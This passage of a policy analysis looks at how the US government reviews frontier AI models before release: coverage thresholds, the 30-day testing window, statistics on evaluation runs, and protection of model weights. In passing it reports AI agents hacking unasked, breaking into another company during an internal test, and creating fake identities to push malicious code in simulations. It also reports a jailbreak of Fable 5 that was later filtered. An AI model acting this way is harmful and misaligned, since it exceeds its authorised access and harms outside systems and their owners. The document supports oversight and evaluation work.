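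Few defenders of the compute threshold claim that it measures danger. LawAI, a legal research group, calls it an "excellent initial filter" and recommends testing capabilities as well. Under European law, a developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model for designing proteins that took only 10²⁴ operations to train.

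California's definitions are harder to correct. Legislators removed a provision that would have let the state's Attorney General adjust them by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. The state's technology department reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

### Measured capability

Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" rather than on training compute. Officials have not described the benchmark's tasks. In a simple cyber evaluation, the evaluator gives the model a program with a known flaw and checks whether it can find the flaw and write a working exploit. In a harder one, the model starts with access to one machine on a simulated company network and has to reach another, and the evaluator records how many of the necessary steps it completes. A computer can mark both kinds of evaluation,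 so cyber ability is easier to score than most dangerous skills.

The score still depends on how the evaluator runs the test. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A criminal with money can pay for the extra attempts, so a test that allows only one will understate the danger. A useful threshold therefore has to specify how many attempts, how much time and which tools the model gets, as well as the passing score.

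Chance also affects whether a model near the threshold is covered. On a test of 100 tasks, a model that solves 60 per cent on average will usually score between 50 and 70. If the threshold is 60, the model has a roughly even chance of being covered. That might be tolerable if the developer could see the result and ask for another run. But Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate", sets no deadline for a reply, and gives developers little ability to challenge a designation.

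A developer can't predict the result either, because it can't see the benchmark. Latham & Watkins advises companies building large models with strong cyber capabilities to ask the agencies whether their models are covered. The firm expected the federal definition to cover no more models than the state laws do, because the administration dislikes heavy regulation. A cyber test could still cover models that the state laws don't, such as a small model specially trained to find software flaws.

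The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the further objection that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for funding. The agencies would still make the final decision.

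Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that if finding a dangerous ability brings a model under regulation, developers have a reason not to look for it. Government testing partly solves this, but under the order a developer can decline to submit the model. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that refusals by major developers, or narrow criteria, could leave gaps in coverage. Avoiding the test is also risky for the developer, because outsiders will examine the model after release, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed how quickly the Commerce Department can act on what they report.

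Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, because its scores can no longer be used to distinguish a good model from a better one. Officials can still use a saturated benchmark to show that a model is above a fixed threshold, but they can't usefully raise the threshold, because the difference between a score of 98 and a score of 99 means very little. If they leave the threshold where it is, every serious developer's models will eventually be covered.

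This could happen quickly. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 appeared. Some tasks may not separate frontier models from weaker ones even at the start. Anthropic claimed that much weaker models can also write the exploit demonstration from the Fable 5 dispute. If so, that task would be nearly useless in a benchmark for frontier models.

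The Federal Register text requires the agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, so presumably they will keep adding harder tasks. Keeping the tasks secret should help, because developers can't easily train a model on problems they have never seen. But it also prevents outsiders from judging how close models are to the maximum score.

### Is cyber ability enough?

Testing only a model's cyber abilities keeps the test short and suits the NSA, which knows more about computer intrusion than about disease. Theo Bearman thinks this is too narrow. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, he says officials should also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, and a model's ability to speed up AI research by itself. Otherwise, he argues, the government may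 not see those risks until they materialise.

California's law defines catastrophic risk more broadly, by the harm a model could help cause. A single incident qualifies if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, whether it involves a virus or a computer program. This definition affects what developers must prepare for, but the law still uses compute to determine which models are frontier models.

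Adding biology to the federal test would not require a new institution, because CAISI already evaluates models for help with biological and chemical weapons. It would make the test slower and less certain, because someone with the right training has to judge whether a set of laboratory instructions would work, whereas a computer can check whether an exploit does. More tests also mean more false alarms. If each of four independent tests has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. Even so, the case for including biology is strong, because a 30-day delay to a harmless model costs its developer some sales, while a dangerous model that passes the test could help someone cause an epidemic.

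Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it, is harder to define with a threshold. A cyber benchmark measures whether a model can break into a network when asked, not whether it would do so unasked. The Center for American Progress cites "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents" as a reason for Congress to act, and a model with a middling cyber score might still hack unasked. But researchers disagree about how to measure such tendencies, which may also change during training, so they are an unreliable basis for deciding whether to cover a model. Officials could more easily test for them once a model is covered for another reason.

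The White House accord of September 2026 goes further than the order on these subjects. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists controls for biosecurity and chemical threats, and for models that hack or gain unintended access to other systems. According to CNA, the signatories also agreed in December to announce, by the end of the year, a process for monitoring whether models behave as intended. These commitments do not bring more models into the government's review.

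Models that developers never release are another gap. Joe O'Brien, also writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wants the NSA to consider them explicitly, because companies use their most capable models internally first and may never release some. The order lets a developer ask about such a model, but the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, which these models don't have. The EU's Act does apply to internal deployment, with narrow exceptions, according to legal research that Ansari cites, but regulators haven't worked out much of what that means in practice.

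### Position relative to the best models

The word "frontier" implies a comparison with other models, and the EU's AI Act makes that comparison explicit. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, as quoted in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). As a convenient proxy, it presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) therefore warns that the models in the systemic-risk class may change as the technology improves.

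The American framework seems to use a similar idea. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which relies on several people briefed on the White House meetings, reports that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The sources found no clear definition of either term. The reported wording also differs from the order, which mentions only cyber ability. The classified benchmark might supply the missing definitions, or "national security risks" might be broad enough to include biological weapons, but it is impossible to tell without the framework's text.

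Suppose Heron, the model from the earlier example, is covered when it launches in May. The following January, a smaller company finishes Egret, which gets the same cyber score as Heron, but by then several other models score higher. A fixed cyber threshold would cover Egret, but a state-of-the-art test probably would not, even though Egret has every ability that worried officials about Heron.

Officials would find it hard to justify exempting Egret without at least looking at its safeguards. An exemption has some merit, because anyone can already pay to use Heron and defenders have had months to repair the flaws it finds. But Heron's customers use it subject to safeguards and account checks. If Egret's safeguards are weaker, criminals may get help that Heron's developer has been refusing them. Many hospitals and water companies will also not have installed every patch by January.

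Leading developers have a commercial reason to object as well. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, so Egret's developer could launch without a 30-day wait.

A relative test is also hard for a developer to plan around, because the result depends on what its competitors release. If one of them launches a stronger model in the second week of Heron's review, Heron may no longer be state of the art. The agreement could avoid this by fixing a model's status on the day the developer asks for a determination.

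A relative test gives regulators a steadier workload. Kumar and Manning tried a version that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 35, whereas they forecast that the number above either fixed threshold would grow faster every year. If the largest training runs keep doubling in size about every six months, the rate reported in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a record-setting model would fall outside this test about 20 months later. A test based on "state of the art" has no such end point unless the agreement defines one.

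### The exclusion of open-weight models

Besides excluding open models from review, the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on them once developers have released them, according to Axios' sources.

Supporters of excluding open models can point to the limits of a voluntary framework. Some of the strongest open models are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen, and their developers have no reason to seek the White House's goodwill. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. If it covered open models, the burden would fall on American developers but not their Chinese competitors. Strict month-long limits on who may handle the weights also seem excessive if the developer is about to publish them.

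The case against excluding open-weight models is that nobody can recall published weights or repair their safeguards the way Anthropic repaired Fable 5's, so a government that wants to examine such a model has to do so before release. The exclusion also lets developers avoid review by publishing a model's weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the policy could give Chinese open-source companies a boost that the administration does not want.

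How much the exclusion matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Heron's partners start looking for flaws on 1 April. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears six months later, attackers can run it without any safeguards from 1 October. If the lag is only three months, they can do so from 1 July, which leaves little time for a rural hospital that must test each patch before installing it.

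Deleting "closed" from the reported definition might not be enough to cover an open-weight model six months behind the leaders, because such a model may not count as state of the art. Officials would also need a fixed capability threshold.

A compromise is possible with American developers. The reported disclaimer protects open models after release, so officials could still invite developers to submit a model before publishing its weights, and could promise not to restrict it afterwards. The government would at least know about the model before its release and could warn software makers. Chinese models need other measures. The Commerce Department has considered adding Chinese developers to its Entity List, which restricts dealings with foreign companies, and other officials have considered an advisory against using their models, according to Axios. Neither measure would stop a criminal from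 downloading a Chinese model.

### Size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products change quickly and whose risks depend on how the whole firm behaves. In their sample wording, a law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A company knows its budget in advance, and legislators can follow it more easily than changes in training methods. The approach also covers dangers that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method, sabotage by an employee, or hundreds of small models working together.

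Ball, who joined the White House science office after writing the paper, appears to have kept this view after the export controls of June 2026. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* reproduces a passage, apparently by Ball, that gives a constitutional reason for it. Free speech protections may limit what a government can do to a language model, but they should be less of an obstacle to rules about how a company operates.

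California's law already considers both company size and training compute. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies are large enough, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

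Revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. A well-funded start-up may build an excellent model before it has many customers, while a large software company may sell a mediocre one. Research spending is a better guide but, as with compute, the amount needed to reach a given ability falls over time. If it falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that costs $1 billion to reach now will cost about $110 million in two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators might need to change a spending threshold, though less often than they would need to change one based on models. They also consider it an advantage that a spending threshold would leave out small companies, which are less able to afford compliance.

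A size test is useful for deciding which developers should be talking to the government, but not which models the NSA should examine. A company that spends $1 billion a year may release a dozen models and updates in that time, most of which don't need a classified review.

### A public screen before a classified test

The tests could complement each other fairly well. Officials could publish a simple compute or spending threshold and run the classified benchmark only on models that meet it. LawAI recommends combining compute with capability tests in roughly this way, and Ansari also considers training compute useful for a first screen but insufficient by itself.

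The order currently provides only the classified test, so each developer must guess whether to request it. With a public screen, Heron's developer would know while planning the training run that it should book an assessment. The NSA could then tell the developer whether Heron was covered without revealing the tasks or the passing score.

The screen should be fairly loose, because missing a dangerous model is much worse than catching a harmless one. Testing a harmless model takes some of the developer's and the government's time, but a dangerous model that the screen misses never reaches the benchmark. A loose screen does mean more work for the evaluators. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply an average of about 37 new models a year above 10²⁵ operations between April 2025 and the end of 2028, and about 22 above 10²⁶. CAISI reported a total of "more than 40" evaluations by May 2026.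 Some of the 37 would be Chinese models that nobody submits, and others would be minor variants, but the 10²⁵ threshold would probably still require considerably more staff.

Even a loose screen will miss an efficient model from a small company. The EU therefore lets the Commission designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. An American version could let CAISI or the NSA invite a developer to take the test when a customer or researcher reports a surprising ability. The developer could refuse, and one about to publish its weights would have little to gain by accepting.

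## How long should the government's assessment last?

If the NSA decides that Heron is covered, evaluators need time with it before anyone else outside the company gets it. The order gives them "up to 30 days". A draft that leaked in May gave them up to 90, and companies reportedly wanted 14. In the published accounts of how Washington settled on 30, people argue about the burden on developers and the race with China but hardly mention how long testing takes.

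### From 90 days to 30

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the draft in full. The Standard's *Who killed Trumps AI order*, which carries a report from the news agency AFP, reports, citing The Information and other outlets, that technology companies requested the 14 days.

Most accounts agree that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, helped stop the May draft. He reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary process might one day become mandatory. Sacks had said on his podcast that month that pre-release approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because developers were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied Trump before he called off the signing. Musk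 denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave the simpler explanation that Trump "just hates regulation".

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits the revival to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, working with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI firms also told the administration it could not put off an order forever, since their models were getting more powerful. Trump approved the new version on the night of 1 June, once he thought enough of the industry would accept 30 days.

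A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) says that Sacks secured the shorter window and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it to be compulsory. The second claim seems to conflict with the leaked draft, in which the framework was already voluntary, unless the source meant a different version. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the 30 days as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

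According to CyberScoop, Sacks called the change "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases. That holds only for developers that can hand over a testable model 30 days before its preview and have other work to finish in the meantime. As the bargaining example showed, the burden of a review depends heavily on how much it overlaps with that other work.

### What the clause leaves open

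In the Federal Register text, the 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners. WIRED describes them as the 30 days before public release, and a Congressional Research Service paper uses both descriptions. The two releases can be far apart because the order does not say how long partners should have exclusive access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview, so a full 30-day review before that preview would have started about six weeks before the public launch. Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to partners in April and was still adding organisations in June, as the preview grew from roughly 50 to 200. In such a case, the government's 30 days could end months before the public gets access.

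It is also unclear when the 30 days start. The clause gives the government access to "covered frontier models", but nobody knows whether a model is covered until someone has run the benchmark on it, which requires access. If the time spent on the benchmark counts towards the 30 days, the evaluators have less time for everything else. If it doesn't, the process has no fixed length, because the order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. If that decision took two weeks, Heron's developer would have to hand the model over on 16 February instead of 2 March to keep its preview on 1 April.

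The order also doesn't specify whether the assessment period can be paused. Evaluators have a fair case for a pause when the developer causes the delay. If the connection to the model fails and the company takes a week to repair it, the evaluators lose almost a quarter of their time. But if officials can pause the assessment period whenever they have another question, the developer no longer has an end date to plan around. An agreement could start the period on the day evaluators first run the model successfully and pause it only while the developer's system is down.

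If the 30 days end without a result, the developer may go ahead under the order. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, explicitly covers this case. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would give the NSA 30 days and possibly another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline.

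This gives officials a strong reason to finish on time. But a dangerous model could reach the public because the office was short of staff that month. The parties to a voluntary agreement could reduce this risk by requiring an interim report on the last day that lists any unfinished tests, and by letting the evaluators continue testing after the preview begins. CAISI's agreements with developers already allow testing after release.

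### Inside a 30-day assessment

An assessment begins with setting up secure access. The developer gives the evaluators access to a copy of the model, on its own machines or the government's, and the two sides agree on who may log in. The storage rules and access logs that Axios' sources described would add to this work.

The evaluators then connect the model to their tests. A model attacking a simulated network needs software that lets it enter commands, read the results and keep notes. Faults in that software can make a capable model look incompetent, so evaluators do trial runs and fix their software before they count any results.

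After the real runs, experts read the records. A run may fail because the model lacked the skill, but it may also fail because the model refused or ran out of time, or because the simulated network crashed. A successful run can also mislead if the model found a shortcut in the test that a real network would not offer. The experts then write a report, and the developer checks it for factual errors and trade secrets. If the experts found a problem, the developer tries to fix it and the evaluators test again.

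Suppose Heron's assessment takes four days for access, five for set-up, eight for the runs, six for analysis and three for the report. That is 26 days in total, which leaves four days, 28 to 31 March, for all repairs and retests before the preview on 1 April.

Four days is probably too short. In the Fable 5 case, 18 days passed between the Commerce Department's letter and the end of the controls, and in that time Anthropic trained a new filter and CAISI tested it. Some of the 18 days presumably went on negotiation, but the company had strong reasons to hurry. A repair of that length would have to start on day 13 of Heron's review, while the evaluators were still testing. The evaluators should therefore tell the developer about a serious problem on the day they find it, without waiting for the report.

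Extra time does not guarantee that evaluators will find everything, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5.

### How long have real reviews taken?

GPT-5.6 was the first prominent model to go through government testing after the order. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, and expected a broad release within weeks unless an "additional testing period" raised concerns. CAISI did that testing. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had permission to proceed, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the general release on 9 July.

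If the extra round began with the preview, it took 11 days at most. The whole assessment took longer, because OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities before the preview. The order of events matters as much as the length, and here it differed from Section 3, under which the government examines the model before the partners get it. CAISI was still testing the model while about 20 companies were using it. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI's executives said on the day of the preview that no voluntary framework existed yet.

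The framework was in place when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that Sam Altman confirmed the company had taken part in a voluntary review, but does not report how long it took. The rollout began on 3 September, exactly 30 days after the White House briefed companies on the framework, so a full review under the finished document would have had to start on the day of the briefing. The review was probably shorter, or officials had already begun testing under CAISI's separate agreement with OpenAI.

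UK AISI also tested Astra. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The article appeared on 29 September, nearly four weeks into the rollout. OpenAI may have known the results much earlier, since evaluators can warn a developer privately long before they publish.

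CAISI's reports might show how long its evaluations take, but the centre abruptly stopped publishing them, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* also describes staff departures and the lack of a permanent director. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. An office of that size may need most of 30 days for work a larger team could finish in two weeks.

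### How many runs are enough?

Even a well-funded team can learn only a limited amount from a few attempts. In one UK AISI test, a model tries to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten runs, and a newer checkpoint (a copy of the model saved later in its development) succeeded in six of ten.

Ten runs of each version are too few to show that the later one is better, even though it succeeded six times and the earlier one three. An exact 95 per cent confidence interval is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. It runs from about 7 to 65 per cent for three successes in ten and from about 26 to 88 per cent for six, so the two ranges overlap considerably. If the versions were equally capable and finished nine of the twenty runs between them, chance alone would split the nine six to three or more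 unevenly about 37 per cent of the time.

Suppose the true rates really are 30 and 60 per cent, and evaluators want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number of runs they need for each version is about

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 42,

where 0.45 is the average of the two rates. That makes 84 runs in total. Computers can do many of them at once, so the runs themselves need not take long, but people still have to read the records. If each record takes an analyst half a day, 84 of them take one analyst 42 working days, or four analysts a little over two weeks. A 30-day window contains only about 21 working days, and this is only one test.

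Evaluators do not always need such a precise comparison. If they want to know whether a model can complete the attack at all, one genuine success is enough, and they may get it on the first afternoon. Showing that a model can't do it takes many more attempts. If it fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To bring that limit down to 5 per cent, they need 59 failures in a row.

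The time an assessment needs depends on the model's capabilities. Evaluators can identify a very dangerous model quickly, but they need weeks to assess one that fails most of its runs. The Congressional Research Service warned that the order's review period might be too short to identify risks. Evaluators are most likely to reach the wrong conclusion about models near the threshold and abilities that a model shows only occasionally.

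### Which version should the government test?

The two Mythos results also show why the timing of testing matters. If the threshold were finishing half of the runs, the earlier checkpoint would fall below it and the later one would cross it. The intervals show that the difference may be luck, but a developer that keeps training a model expects it to improve. If officials had tested only the earlier checkpoint, they might have cleared a model that was about to become twice as likely to succeed.

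According to people who spoke to Axios, officials at the White House meetings on 4 August encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release, rather than early-stage ones. Testing these later models makes the results more relevant to what customers will use, particularly for safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model, so a test of raw hacking ability would give much the same result for both, but testers would learn very little about Mythos 5 from testing Fable 5's filters.

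The drawback is that problems are harder to fix in a nearly finished model. If evaluators find in December that a half-trained Heron is unusually good at breaking into networks, its developer has months to design safeguards. If they find this on 20 March, the developer must either postpone the preview or go ahead with a hurried repair.

A repair also produces a version that nobody has tested. If the developer only adds a filter, the evaluators can try to get past it and keep their other results. Retraining the model may change what it can do, so they would have to repeat more of the work. The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access again before they deploy a model that they have substantially modified. A voluntary agreement needs a similar rule, because software companies change their products constantly. The developer could list every change it makes after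 the test begins, and the evaluators could repeat a short set of tasks to check for unexpected changes in the model. With only ten runs, though, they might easily miss a jump in its success rate from 30 to 60 per cent.

### The cost of waiting

The commercial value of a new model fades quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into a single capabilities index, and the median model to reach the top stays there for about seven weeks. If a developer could otherwise launch at once and its rivals do not wait, a 14-day delay uses up less than a third of that time, and a 30-day delay uses up about 60 per cent. With a 90-day delay, the typical leader would launch about six weeks after a better model had appeared.

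This comparison overstates the loss in some cases. A company that loses the top place on an index does not necessarily lose revenue, because customers who have built products on its model may not leave as soon as another scores higher. If every leading developer goes through the same review, their launches are all delayed together and none of them loses its place to another. Developers outside the framework, including the Chinese ones, would still gain ground.

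Delay also harms the people early access is meant to help. Suppose an open-weight model as capable as Heron will be released on 1 July whatever Heron's developer does. If the government's review starts on 2 March and lasts 30 days, the twenty partners get Heron on 1 April and have three months to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. If the review lasts 90 days, they get Heron on 31 May and have only one month.

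WIRED describes those extra 60 days as a period in which officials have the model to themselves so that they can find and address vulnerabilities. If that includes flaws in the government's own networks, officials would be using the time both to evaluate the model and to improve their own defences, and these uses conflict. An evaluation ends when the evaluators know what the model can do, but a search for flaws in federal software could go on almost indefinitely, so an agency that wanted the model for its own defence would always have a reason to ask for more time. It would be better to let the agency continue its search as one of the trusted partners, so that the hospitals and banks don't have to wait for it to finish.

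### Fixed, scaled or continuous?

A fixed window is the simplest arrangement. Every developer knows when the review will end, and officials cannot punish a company by making it wait longer than its rivals. But a fixed window gives a minor update as much time as a new model with abilities nobody has seen before.

Officials could instead match the time to the risk. Sacks said not every new release would face a 30-day review, which is a crude version of this idea. A finer version might give every covered model ten days, and add twenty if it comes close to a limit the parties set in advance or does something the evaluators cannot explain. This would need fewer staff as well as less time. The forecasts in the last section imply about 37 models a year above the European compute threshold. If every review took 30 days, about three would be under way at any time; at 90 days, there would be about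 nine. The same staff would then be split among nine models, so tripling the window would not give each model more of their time.

Scaling the assessment's length makes it less predictable, since a developer learns only on day ten whether it will get its model back on day eleven or day thirty-one. The parties can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in advance on the maximum length and the reasons for an extension. A developer could then plan for the longer period and benefit if the assessment ends early.

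The third possibility is to let evaluators test checkpoints throughout training. They would see a dangerous ability as it emerged, which would give the developer time to respond. But they would also see far more of the company's secrets, over a much longer period, and would spend part of their time on versions that are never released. The administration reportedly asked for nearly finished models, which suggests that it does not want to work this way, at least for the main assessment.

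A mixture is probably best, because much of the preparation does not require the final model. Heron's developer could lend the evaluators an early copy in February, just to arrange access and get their tests working. Those two steps took nine days in the timetable above. The evaluators could then start their runs on 2 March and finish their report after 17 days. That would leave 13 days for repairs and retests instead of four, with the preview still on 1 April.

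## How secure must a model be before it is deployed?

Thirteen days for repairs will help Heron's developer only if it knows what counts as broken, and the order sets no standard for that.

People in these talks use "security" for three different requirements: that thieves cannot copy the model's weights, that customers cannot get dangerous help from it, and that it does not reach outside systems on its own while its developer is testing or using it.

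A model can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Amazon's researchers got their answers from Fable 5 by prompting it, so better protection for the weights would have made no difference. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on securing internal models, reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor. The group could use the model without stealing its weights. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during an internal test that involved no customers, so a filter on customer requests would not have stopped them.

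Developers already separate the first two requirements. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison lists the security of model weights and the safeguards on a deployed model as separate elements.

### Protecting the weights

Most discussions of weight theft use a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. In its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues rank a developer's defences by the strongest attacker they would probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs. Level 2 stops professional criminals who look for easy targets. Level 3 should stop organised cybercrime groups and the developer's own employees. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and Level 5 should stop the same agencies when they make the theft a top priority.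 The report identifies 38 ways to attack and estimates which attackers could manage each, according to a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

The scale helps to show whether a demand fits its purpose. Lutnick's letter of 12 June named Chinese and Russian military intelligence as the danger. Levels 1 to 3 are not designed to stop such agencies, and Level 4 is not designed to stop them if they made obtaining a model a top priority. Even Level 5 offers no guarantee, since *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements, defines it as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions.

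It is hard to tell which security level the leading developers have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gives only a personal estimate because the companies don't disclose their level. Their policies mostly promise stronger protection as models improve. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further measures. Future AGI (2026), a software vendor's comparison, considers Anthropic's policy the most prescriptive because it commits the company in advance to particular RAND levels. But a company can promise a level without having reached it, and Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders have no reliable way to check developers' security claims.

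A company's spending is sometimes better evidence than its policy of how secure it thinks a model must be. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reproduces a 30 November statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). A six-week delay is expensive in this industry, so Anthropic presumably thought its existing precautions were not good enough for the next model.

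The European code of practice lets each company define its own security goal instead of imposing a level. Under Commitment 6, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reproduces it, signatories promise "adequate cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure along the entire lifecycle. Each company must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside attackers that don't work for a state. Protection against those attackers is close to RAND's Level 3, and the company decides whether its model's abilities call for more.

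Higher security levels cost money and make a model harder to use. Suppose Heron's weights take up two terabytes. Over a connection of ten gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes. If the data centre's hardware can't send out more than one megabyte a second, the theft would take 23 days, giving the guards some chance of noticing. But that limit also applies to the answers sent to customers. At 200 characters a second each, it would allow about 5,000 people to use Heron at once, far too few for a popular product.

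RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a Level 5 design that relies on such restrictions. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them with devices that let data flow in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components. Its drawbacks include limited connectivity and fixed software, which would not suit a developer that updates its product every week.

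Nobody seems to know the full cost of reaching Security Level 5. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes a small pilot project to find out, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach that level. A negotiator who insisted on Level 5 before any release would therefore be asking developers to pause releases for some time.

The framework's reported terms are much less exact than RAND's scale. Sources told Axios that they include high-security storage, staff limits and access logs. These measures would protect against some of the attackers on RAND's scale, but the sources did not specify a security level or a type of attacker.

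Limiting staff access may reduce the risk of a leak more than it seems to. If each of 200 engineers had a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights during the review, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent. With 20 engineers it would be 2 per cent. Logs make it easier to discover who leaked the weights, which should discourage some people from trying, but they don't block a leak.

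The sources also didn't say whose computers would hold the model. A copy on government computers gives thieves a second target. Connecting to the developer's computers instead avoids a second copy, but the developer might see the classified tasks. The NSA may therefore want its own copy for the benchmark, even if CAISI can run its unclassified tests remotely.

Protecting a model's weights does not protect the methods used to produce them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal a developer's technical ideas, some of which a person could pass on in a short conversation or pick up by glancing at a screen. Evaluators who ask detailed questions about training will learn some of these ideas, so the agreement also needs rules on what they may ask and whom they may tell.

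### What Anthropic agreed to

Negotiators have one public precedent for safeguards against misuse, the terms on which Fable 5 returned. Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to several things, including detecting and addressing security risks proactively, according to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters. On 30 June, Anthropic listed four commitments, which it described as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It did not call them conditions of release, so it is unclear how much they overlap with the terms in Lutnick's letter.

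Anthropic's first commitment is to give officials expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with the officials. The company also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for testing, and show officials its threat reports before publishing them. It offered computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

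None of this gives an official a way to decide whether the next model is safe enough. The commitments set no passing score and no deadline more specific than "quickly."

Anthropic made a narrow repair by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* accurately calls it a single filter tuned to block one technique. The 99 per cent figure does not measure how often Fable 5 resists attacks in general.

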